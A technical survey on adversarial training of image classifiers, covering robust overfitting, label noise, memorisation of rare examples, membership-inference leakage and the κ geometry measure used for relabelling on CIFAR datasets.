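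CIFAR-10 meets neither set of conditions. Its images are too far apart for an attack to reach a mislabelled example, and with 3,072 dimensions the condition d ≥ n² would allow only about 55 training images. In an example from Paleka and Sanyal, most of the data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube, but a share r lies in a small cube no wider than the attack radius. On the order of 1/η examples are then enough to make a constant fraction of that share attackable. Wrong labels could therefore be harmful among near-duplicate images but harmless elsewhere in the same dataset.

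In practice, robust accuracy is poor even when the labels are nearly clean. *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes adversarial training on CIFAR-10 as a weak form of benign overfitting, with natural test accuracy above 80% but robust test accuracy of only about 50%. Wang and colleagues see no conflict with their theorem, since it covers one kind of data and a limited perturbation. Experiments also show less overfitting when the perturbation is small.

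It is harder to say how much memorised wrong labels add to this loss. The gap that Dong and colleagues measured grows with the noise rate, but a noisier training set has both more wrong labels to memorise and fewer correct ones to learn from. Training a second network on only the correctly labelled images would separate these two effects. If both networks had the same robust test accuracy, memorising the wrong labels would be harmless in the sense of the theory.

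## Why does adversarial training still overfit late in training?

Even when nearly all the training labels are correct, an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then falls late in training, while its robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Most explanations attribute the fall to memorisation, but they differ on which examples cause it and whether the labels of those examples count as wrong.

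### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this effect robust overfitting. They ran PGD-AT to the end of training on four datasets and compared each run's best robust test accuracy with its average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
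| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a network that another group released, and its accuracy near the end of training varied widely from one epoch to the next.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the stopping point, and a ResNet-18 reached a robust test accuracy of 53.1%. Training to the end with data augmentation did worse, reaching 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

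Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD-AT. In the 2019 comparison, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.61%, almost ten percentage points higher than PGD-AT. Rice and colleagues used PGD-AT to train the architecture from the TRADES experiments, stopped at the best epoch, and got 57.7% against a 20-step attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

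### Why natural accuracy does not fall too

Dong and colleagues measured the natural and robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Between the epoch with the best robust test accuracy and the last epoch, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 52.64% to 44.92%, while natural accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. Robust accuracy also fell under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, from 47.74% to 41.84%.

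The two trends are compatible because robust error has two parts. If the attack never corrects a misclassified image, the test images divide as follows.

| Test images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 16.25% | 15.18% |
| Correct, but misclassified under attack | 31.11% | 39.90% |
| Correct under attack | 52.64% | 44.92% |

The decision boundary has moved close enough to almost 900 more of the 10,000 test images for the attack to succeed, but it has crossed few of them. Natural accuracy changes only when the boundary crosses an image. The flat natural test curves of Zhu and colleagues therefore don't rule out robust overfitting in their networks.

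### Labels made noisy by perturbation

Dong and colleagues suggest that adversarial training itself makes the training labels noisy. It trains the network to give "cat" a probability of 1 throughout the perturbation ball around a photograph labelled "cat". But some cats look a little like dogs and naturally lie close to the decision boundary, so a label that is correct for the photograph is too confident for a perturbed copy. The wrong labels that Sanyal and colleagues found in the same datasets are different, because they were wrong for the original photographs too.

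Robust overfitting did not occur when ε was small, as we would expect if larger perturbations make the inherited labels less appropriate. Two networks trained from different random starts also tended to have high adversarial loss on the same training images. The rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, which means they ranked more than nine in ten pairs of images in the same order. This shows that difficulty is not an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the labels are noisy, because an unusual image with a correct label would also be hard for both networks.

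Another group, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, made the argument precise. They treat the true label of an image as a set of probabilities. If perturbed images of a certain kind show their original class only 90% of the time, labelling them all with that class is equivalent to a noise rate of 0.1. For a small perturbation found in one step, they derive a lower bound on the implied noise rate in a training set of n examples, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

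$$\text{noise rate}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the given label before the perturbation, L limits how steeply that probability changes with the input, and σₘ and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures in the ball. For small ε, the main term grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every image were completely unambiguous, q would be 1 and the bound would give no guarantee.

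The bound is more useful for identifying what matters than as an estimate. It assumes that the attack uses the true probabilities and that these curve noticeably throughout the ball, although they should be almost flat for a clear photograph. A second theorem replaces the true probabilities with those of a trained network, but its error term depends on how many balls it takes to cover the training images. At the usual radius, nearly every CIFAR-10 image needs its own ball, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Larger balls reduce that term but increase another, which grows with the steepness of the network.

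Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, then used standard training to fit a new network to these fixed images. The new network clearly overfitted at ε = 16/255, while a network trained on the unperturbed images did not. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting either, even at a radius of 80/255, which they chose to make test error comparable. The overfitting therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation and can occur even if the attack doesn't change during training.

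They also trained much longer than usual. The robust test error of a large network (WRN-28-5) fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, and a small network's error fell throughout. Standard training also shows double descent as training time increases, but often only with substantial label noise. Rice and colleagues had concluded that robust overfitting and double descent were separate phenomena, because larger networks did better but longer training did not. The longer runs suggest that Rice and colleagues stopped training before the second descent. However, the second descent is only indirect evidence of label noise, because the inference relies on an analogy with standard training.

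### The learning rate

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) offers a rival explanation, which treats adversarial training as a game between the attack and the network. The explanation concerns non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a class but that a small perturbation can reverse. While the learning rate is high, the network cannot memorise the non-robust features in the perturbed training images, and the game stays balanced. After the learning rate drops, the network can memorise them, and attacks on test images can exploit this. In the paper's experiments, adding stronger non-robust features to the training data caused a larger fall in robust test accuracy, and this effect was less obvious when the learning rate did not drop.

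The sudden drop in learning rate can't be the whole cause of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues still found it with schedules that lower the rate gradually, and Dong, Liu and Shang found it with a fixed rate. A lower rate probably just makes memorisation easier. In the noisy-label runs of Zhu and colleagues, standard training also memorised wrong labels rapidly after the second drop.

### Temporal ensembling

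If overconfident labels are the problem, softer ones should help. Dong and colleagues adapted temporal ensembling, a method from semi-supervised learning, which keeps a running average pᵢ of the network's predictions for each training image. After each epoch, they update it by

$$p_i\ \leftarrow\ 0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

and they add a penalty to PGD-AT for departing from this average:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)}\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2\Big\}$$

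The hat means the average has been rescaled to sum to 1. The weight w rises gradually to 30, so the network can fit the easy examples normally at first.

Suppose the average for a hard-to-classify image of a cat is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Cross-entropy alone would keep pushing the "cat" probability towards 1, but with w = 30, the combined loss at a perturbed copy is lowest when that probability is about 0.61. The average can still drift upwards, but each epoch moves it only a tenth of the way towards the current prediction.

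The table compares temporal ensembling with two other remedies on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing gives every label the same small amount of uncertainty. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects training examples for the other that are probably labelled correctly.

| Method | Natural accuracy, last | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.82% | 52.64% | 44.92% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
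| with label smoothing | 85.16% | 53.70% | 48.90% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| with co-teaching | 82.22% | 51.27% | 50.52% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| with temporal ensembling | 82.79% | 55.79% | 54.83% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Temporal ensembling nearly removes the late fall in robust accuracy and also raises its peak, so it does more than early stopping. It lowers natural accuracy by about two percentage points. On SVHN, it raised the final robust accuracy under PGD from 46.97% to 59.05%.

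Dong, Liu and Shang instead trained one network adversarially, then trained a second on a mixture of the first network's predictions and the given labels. They used held-out data to choose the proportions of the mixture and the sharpness of the predictions. The difference in accuracy under AutoAttack between the best and last epochs shrank from 5.93 to 0.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.04 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100. With the settings recommended in earlier work, the CIFAR-10 difference was still 2.43 points. The softness of the labels therefore matters, as the noisy-label explanation predicts.

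### Flipping labels on purpose

Adding wrong labels can also reduce robust overfitting. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) flips a share of the training labels at random at the start of each epoch, then runs adversarial training. The share starts at 5% and grows by a tenth of its current value whenever the moving average of robust accuracy on held-out images, taken over several epochs, falls. For PGD-AT, it can rise to 60%.

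With standard adversarial training, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 48.09% at the best epoch to 43.30% at the last. With NoiLIn, it fell only from 48.74% to 47.93%. On a larger network, NoiLIn's final robust accuracy was 50.62%, about the same as with temporal ensembling (50.32%). NoiLIn also improved robust accuracy when the training set already contained wrong labels, at noise rates up to 0.5.

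Wrong labels usually make networks more vulnerable, but NoiLIn draws new ones in every epoch. A network can memorise a cat image labelled "dog" if the label never changes, but not if the label is "cat" in most epochs and "dog", "ship" or "frog" in others.

Averaged over many epochs, the changing labels amount to label smoothing. But with label smoothing on the same schedule, robust accuracy fell from 48.68% to 45.23%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the training data, though they acknowledge they can't fully explain it.

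One possible reason is that the gradient for each image keeps changing under NoiLIn. If 40% of the labels are flipped, the average loss on an image of a cat is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. Under label smoothing, the gradient on the "cat" score is zero at that point, so the network can settle there. Under NoiLIn, the gradient there is −0.4 in epochs with the correct label and +0.6 in the others. These values average to zero over many epochs, but each update still disturbs what the network has learned about that image. A high learning rate may have a similar effect.

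Using a wrong label only in the weight update reduces robust overfitting, but using it only in the attack reduces robustness. If the attack uses the label "dog" for a cat, it tries to make the cat look less like a dog. This moves the image away from the boundary, so the network trains on something close to an ordinary cat.

### Hard examples

If the noisy-label explanation is right, a minority of difficult images causes the overfitting. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 by ranking the training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped under PGD-AT, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images barely changed. Both the rise and the fall were larger at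 larger ε.

Lee and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain the role of the radius ε. As in the comparison with SAM, an attack lowers every example's score and so increases its pull on the weights. The absolute increase is larger for a correctly classified example near the boundary than for one far from it, and the difference grows with ε.

The network fitted the 5,000 hardest images by memorising them. Its robust accuracy on these images reached up to 100% when they were in the training set, but was 0% when they were left out. The 0% is partly due to selection, because Lee and colleagues picked images that networks usually get wrong. But robust accuracy on easy images stayed high even when the network had not trained on them.

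Most of the hard images probably have correct labels. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a test accuracy of 77.60%, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest (78.46%), and the network could not have reached that accuracy if most of the labels were wrong. PGD-AT on the same hard images reached a natural accuracy of only 19.92% and a robust accuracy of 8.68%, the latter worse than random guessing. The hard images seem to contain features that identify their class but stop doing so under attack.

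Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but natural accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Lee and colleagues also softened each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image. The next table compares this method with uniform label smoothing of the same average softness, using robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack.

| ε | PGD-AT | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
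|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 83.13% | 84.51% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 71.55% | 74.01% |
| 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |

Removing the hard images no longer helped at the smallest radius, but smoothing by difficulty helped at every radius and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. Weak attacks can make the benefit look larger than it is. On SVHN, smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger attack.

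*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) appears to contradict this. It reports that removing examples with a large loss during training left robust overfitting basically unchanged, while removing those with a small loss eliminated it. The two findings may be compatible, because a hard example has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Removing small-loss examples would then stop the network from fitting memorised labels more and more confidently. Tracking individual hard examples through such a run would test this.

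Which examples are hard also depends on the network. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods and ten random starts, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified at their best epoch. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10. If these images were hard only because perturbation made their labels wrong, a larger network should not be able to learn so many more of them. But larger networks also memorise faster, so some of the difference may come from memorisation by the best epoch.

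Robust overfitting under PGD-AT grew as Lee and Chung replaced more of a set of learnable images, up to 20%, with these unlearnable ones. They then trained networks on the predictions of another robust network, called a teacher, instead of the given labels. Across five such methods, robust test accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 percentage points when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images and 0.53 points when it was uncertain about them. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that softening the labels of hard examples helps.

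### A theory of good natural and poor robust accuracy

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, offer a theory, first posted in 2023, of how natural accuracy can stay high while robust accuracy is poor. It starts from a classifier g that predicts natural images well but is easy to attack. They change it only inside the perturbation balls of the training images:

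$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\text{ for a training input } x_i\\[2pt] g(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If balls with different labels don't overlap, f has zero robust training error. New images almost never fall inside the balls, so f has the same natural accuracy as g and the same vulnerability to adversarial examples. As in the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the training labels can be wrong, but here memorising wrong labels doesn't reduce natural accuracy.

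A network needs roughly nd more weights for f than for g, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training images and d is their dimension. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new images needs exponentially many weights in d. Robust memorisation can therefore require far fewer weights than robust generalisation, although real images may not be the worst case.

To show that training can reach such a solution, Li and Li analysed a two-layer network on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains a signal of length α that is shared by the whole class, and the others contain random noise. With a cubic activation function, the network first learns part of the signal, then almost stops improving on it, and finally memorises the noise of each training image. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the ratio of the time needed to memorise the noise to the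 time needed to learn the signal is

$$n\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}\right)^{3}$$

where d is now the dimension of a patch and σ√d the typical length of its noise. If signal and noise are equally long, memorisation takes about n times as long, because the signal appears in all n images and each noise pattern in only one.

The permitted attack is almost as large as the signal and can nearly erase it. The network can still classify an attacked training image by its noise, which it has memorised. The noise in a test image is new, so under attack the network has almost no information to use and is wrong at least about half the time. Without an attack, the signal is intact and the network classifies the test image correctly. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% natural test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy.

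In this model, the training attack can by assumption alter only the signal patch, so it can't disturb the memorised noise. Real PGD can alter every pixel and should make faint patterns much harder for the network to use. The theorem also covers only the end of training, so it doesn't prove that robust test accuracy was higher earlier, which is the defining feature of robust overfitting.

Lee and Chung's version comes closer to explaining the role of hard examples. Most of their artificial images contain a signal that the network can learn, but a few contain one that it cannot represent. Adversarial training brings the robust test error close to zero if those few are left out. When they are included, the network still learns the main signal, but the unlearnable images keep producing gradients until it memorises the noise of at least one. An attacker can then add that noise to new images and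 overpower the signal, which raises the robust test error to at least about a half. The training attack is again limited to the signal patch, and the predicted rise in error is far larger than the rise of about eight percentage points on CIFAR-10.

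## Can the smoothing tell a wrong label from a rare but correct example?

Adversarial training tends to keep a network's predictions constant around each training point, which makes it harder for the network to fit a label that differs from those of similar examples. Such a label may be wrong, or it may be correct for an unusual example, such as the only hairless cat in the training set. Adversarial training often leaves both kinds of example unfitted, and a network that doesn't fit the hairless cat will probably misclassify other hairless cats too. Measures based on adversarial training can separate the two kinds only if the network has already learned something about the rare example from other images.

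### Why rare examples are worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. In the class "bird", for example, one subpopulation might be a particular species seen from a particular angle. A few subpopulations are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear only once in the training set. If the network can't infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising it.

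Whether this helps depends on how common the subpopulation is. In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n is likely to turn up again in new data, so memorising its one example pays off. One that is a hundred times rarer will hardly ever be seen again. A single example doesn't reveal which case applies, so the best strategy is to memorise them all. Feldman proved that the expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ for every single example that the learner leaves unfitted, where

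$$\tau=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance of drawing that subpopulation exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared exactly once.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, 1,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and 100,000 that each have a frequency of 1 in 5 million. About 368 of the more common subpopulations and 990 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. Leaving all 1,358 of these examples unfitted raises the error by about 0.76 percentage points, of which the 368 account for 0.74 points. Memorising the other 990 barely reduces the error, but the learner can't distinguish them from the 368. In Feldman's example, with 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies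 fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, leaving the examples that appear once unfitted raises the error by about seven percentage points.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. If an example has no similar neighbours, the learner should memorise its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the given label is right with probability 0.8 and each other label with probability 0.022, so memorising the given label gives the best chance of being right, even though a fifth of these labels are wrong. But if a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the true class from its neighbours, and memorising the wrong label may do harm. In principle, a method can therefore detect a wrong label on an example with many similar neighbours, but not on an example with none.

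Differentially private training limits memorisation by restricting how much any one example can affect the network, and this can lower accuracy. Feldman cites networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN with this method, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

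### Self-influence

Self-influence measures how much a network's prediction on a training example depends on having trained on it:

$$P\big[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained on all examples}\big]-P\big[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without example } i\big]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks always classify an image correctly after training on it, and 98% of the time without training on it, its self-influence is 0.02. An odd-looking image that they always get right after training on it, but only 5% of the time otherwise, scores 0.95. A wrong label that the network has fitted also scores close to 1, because a network trained without that example would usually predict the true class.

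Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, because removing each example in turn would take millions of training runs. For every image, they compared the roughly 2,800 networks trained on it with the 1,200 that were not. The same runs also show how much each training image affects the prediction on each test image.

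They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for almost all of the overall drop. Some of this benefit is an artefact of CIFAR-100, since the pairs with an effect above 40 percentage points were mostly near-duplicates or pictures from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a smaller effect, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs.

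Images with a self-influence near 1 included atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, therefore concludes that self-influence can't distinguish useful rare examples from errors, but influence on test examples can. Measuring that influence requires correctly labelled test images that resemble the rare ones, so it is more useful for studying a dataset than for cleaning it.

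### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training stops networks from memorising not only wrong labels but also rare examples, and that this partly explains its lower natural accuracy. They report the following accuracies for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with the original labels. ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation, so its values are not comparable with the usual 8/255.

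| | Standard training (ε = 0) | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training accuracy | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Natural test accuracy | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

At ε = 0.25, the network failed to fit about 1,400 of the 50,000 training images, and at ε = 1.0 it failed to fit about 7,000. If wrong labels are as common in the training set as Northcutt and colleagues found in the test set, about 270 training images are mislabelled. That estimate is a lower bound, but the true number would have to be five times as high to account for all the unfitted images even at ε = 0.25. Most of the unfitted images therefore probably have correct labels.

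To check whether these images were rare, Sanyal and colleagues looked up their self-influence in Feldman and Zhang's data. The images that only standard training fitted had a higher self-influence than their class average. For some test images that only the adversarially trained network misclassified, they also found a nearly identical training image that adversarial training had failed to fit. They picked these pairs by eye from the most influential candidates, so the pairs illustrate the explanation but don't show how much of the lost accuracy it explains.

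A two-dimensional experiment shows the same effect more directly. The data filled separate circles of different sizes, each containing a single class, so a small circle represented a rare subpopulation. Standard training classified every circle correctly but placed the boundary very close to many of them. Adversarial training kept a wider margin around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones, even though every label was correct.

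### Helpful and harmful rare examples

Adversarial training can fit rare examples if it continues long enough. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs. They called a training image atypical if its self-influence exceeded 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. By the end, the network fitted nearly all the atypical images without an attack and about 80% of them under attack.

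As Feldman's argument predicts, natural accuracy on the related test images rose to about 40% as the network fitted more of the atypical training images. Robust accuracy on them stayed at about 10%. Xu and colleagues attribute the low robust accuracy to a lack of data, because robustness generally takes more training examples than natural accuracy and a rare subpopulation may have only one. The ResNet-18 fitted more than 99% of its training images, yet its natural test accuracy was only 57%, so the unfitted rare examples that Sanyal and colleagues point to can't be the only reason adversarial training loses accuracy.

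Some atypical images also reduced accuracy. When Xu and colleagues left all atypical images out of adversarial training, the network reached 92% natural accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. When they included them all, accuracy fell to 85% and 44%. This drop did not occur with standard training. The typical test set excluded images that depend on atypical training images, so the comparison could not show the benefit of including atypical images in training.

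Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images resemble another class. For example, one CIFAR-100 plate looks much like an apple, and a network that learns to call such images plates will confuse the two classes. As further evidence, they report that atypical images reduced the "cosine distance" between the features of different classes. But their formula is for cosine similarity, and a lower similarity would mean the classes were further apart, so this evidence is unclear.

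Their method, Benign Adversarial Training (BAT), gives less weight to such images. If an image has a high self-influence and the network misclassifies its perturbed copy x′, its loss has the weight

$$w=\exp(-a\,q),\qquad q=\max_{c\neq y} f_c(x')$$

where q is the highest probability given to any class other than the label. All other images have a weight of 1. With a = 2, the plate that the network takes for an apple with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.17. An unusual plate for which no wrong class exceeds 0.3 has a weight of 0.55 and can still be learned. BAT also has a second loss term that keeps the features of typical images from different classes apart. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, with a = 1 for BAT.

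| Method | Natural, all | Robust, all | Natural, typical | Natural, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, epoch with best robust accuracy | 56.9% | 27.4% | 90.6% | 29.5% |
| PGD-AT, epoch with best natural accuracy | 57.8% | 21.9% | 88.3% | 40.1% |
| BAT | 59.5% | 27.3% | 92.3% | 36.3% |

BAT gained 2.6 percentage points of natural accuracy over early-stopped PGD-AT without losing robustness, but it does not identify wrong labels. An apple mislabelled "plate" would get about the same weight as a plate that looks like an apple. This is acceptable for BAT, which depends only on whether an example is harmful, but not for someone trying to correct the labels. BAT also requires self-influence values, which took thousands of training runs to estimate.

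### More leakage about the training data

A network can leave more examples unfitted and still depend just as much on individual examples overall. Feldman showed that average memorisation, measured as self-influence, equals in expectation the gap between training and test accuracy. In the three networks of Sanyal and colleagues, this gap is 4.7, 4.5 and 4.4 percentage points. Average memorisation was therefore almost the same at ε = 1.0 as under standard training, even though the network fitted 14% fewer images. Presumably, the adversarially trained network had to memorise some images that a standard network could classify without training on them.

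The gap can also grow. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested how easily an attacker can find out whether an image was in the training set (membership inference). The attacker guesses that an image was in the training set if the network gives its label a probability above some threshold. Random guessing is right 50% of the time when there are equal numbers of training and test images.

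| CIFAR-10 network | Natural accuracy, training / test | Robust accuracy, training / test | Correct guesses, unperturbed images | Correct guesses, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% / 95.01% | 0% / 0% | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| PGD-AT | 99.99% / 87.25% | 96.08% / 46.61% | 74.89% | 75.67% |
| TRADES | 99.50% / 87.99% | 76.06% / 46.50% | 61.18% | 67.08% |

Song and colleagues explain that adversarial training aims for constant predictions around every image but enforces them only around training images, which increases each training image's influence on the model. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images is nearly enough to account for the PGD-AT result. An attacker who perturbs an image and guesses "training set" whenever the prediction stays correct would be right for 96.08% of training images and 53.39% of test images, an average of 74.7%. Leakage also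 increased from 55.85% to 68.83% on a dataset of faces, where knowing that someone's picture was in the training set could matter more.

### The geometry value κ

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless propose a measure from adversarial training that they say separates wrong labels from correct ones and rare examples from typical ones. The geometry value κ is the number of PGD steps it takes to change the prediction away from the given label. For CIFAR-10, they computed it with at most ten steps of 0.007 in a ball of radius 0.031:

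1. Start at the training image with κ = 0.
2. If the network predicts the given label at the current point, add 1 to κ and take one PGD step.
3. Repeat until the prediction changes or ten steps are used up.

κ is 0 if the network predicts a class other than the given label on the unperturbed image, and 10 if it predicts the given label at every check. The smoothing should keep κ low for mislabelled examples, because the network predicts their true class at or very near the image.

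*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced κ for nearly the opposite purpose. Its method gives more weight to examples with a low κ, assuming they are correctly labelled and need more protection from attacks. When some labels are wrong, it would give the most weight to many of the mislabelled examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that the method starts with equal weights because κ is not very informative until the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

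κ is only a rough measure of distance to the boundary. Five steps of 0.007 are enough to reach the edge of the ball, so a value of 8 instead of 6 means that the search took longer inside the ball, not that the boundary is further away. The search can also fail. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows an example on which PGD had almost stopped making progress by step 14 of 50, while a version with momentum and an adaptive step size changed the prediction at step 15. Ordinary PGD would have given this image a high κ although the boundary was within reach.

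### κ and the loss under pair flipping

Methods for finding wrong labels usually look for examples with a high loss. Zhu and colleagues compared how the loss and κ were distributed in an adversarially trained network. With 20% symmetric noise, both separated correct from wrong labels, but κ did so more clearly. With 40% pair flipping, the losses of the two groups overlapped heavily, while κ still separated them well.

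The earlier pair-flipping example suggests why. The losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled cats were 0.51 and 0.92, close enough that small differences between images could make the two groups overlap. But the network predicts "cat" for all the cats, so κ is 0 for every cat labelled "dog" and at least 1 for every cat labelled "cat".

In this example, the only useful information in κ is whether it is 0, which can be checked without an attack by comparing the prediction with the given label. Zhu and colleagues did not include this simpler check in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the PGD steps add. Their plots may also favour κ. They rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 using the smallest and largest values, so a single extreme loss squeezes all the other losses together, whereas κ can't exceed 10. Comparing how many wrong labels each measure finds at the same number of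 false alarms would avoid both problems.

### When rare and wrong examples both have a low κ

The evidence that κ separates typical examples from rare ones is mainly visual. Zhu and colleagues showed randomly chosen images at several values of κ. The images with a high κ were easy to recognise, while those with a low κ included a deer against a confusing background and an oddly shaped 8. They conclude that κ can divide examples with a small loss into typical and rare ones. They also treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images as unlabelled and found that the network's predictions were more often right when κ was high. Most images had a κ of 10, and accuracy was low for the few with a κ of 6 or less.

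These results show that κ is related to how easily the network recognises an image. To separate rare examples from wrong labels, κ would also have to be reliably higher for the rare examples. This holds when the network classifies a rare example correctly, even by a small margin, because κ is then at least 1. If the network hasn't fitted the rare example, κ is 0, the same as for an unfitted wrong label. This is the case for the images that Sanyal and colleagues found adversarial training leaves unfitted. Zhu and colleagues describe images with a very low κ as rare or incorrect.

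How serious the confusion is depends on the noise rate. Suppose adversarial training on 50,000 images fits 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones.

| Noise rate | Correct labels with κ = 0 | Wrong labels with κ = 0 | Share of κ = 0 examples with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | 800 | 86% |

At the high noise rates typical of experiments, most examples with a κ of 0 are errors. In a carefully labelled dataset, most of them would be difficult images with correct labels, and discarding them would remove many of the examples that Feldman argues are worth memorising.

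### Relabelling with κ and the loss

Zhu and colleagues used κ and the loss together to correct labels during adversarial training. They trained a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise for 120 epochs. After epoch 40, they checked each batch of 128 images and replaced an image's label with the network's own prediction if two conditions held:

- κ was below 2.
- The loss on the unperturbed image was among the highest 20% in the batch.

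PGD then attacked the image using its new label, and the network trained on the result.

Requiring both conditions does little to protect rare examples, because a rare example that the network hasn't fitted also has a low κ and a high loss. If the network mistakes an unusual dog for a cat, the algorithm replaces the correct label "dog" with "cat".

The κ condition also effectively makes no use of the number of PGD steps. If κ is 1, the network still predicts the given label on the unperturbed image, so replacing the label with the prediction changes nothing. Apart from small differences due to random starting points, the algorithm can change a label only when κ is 0. In practice, it relabels an image when the network disagrees with its label and the loss is high.

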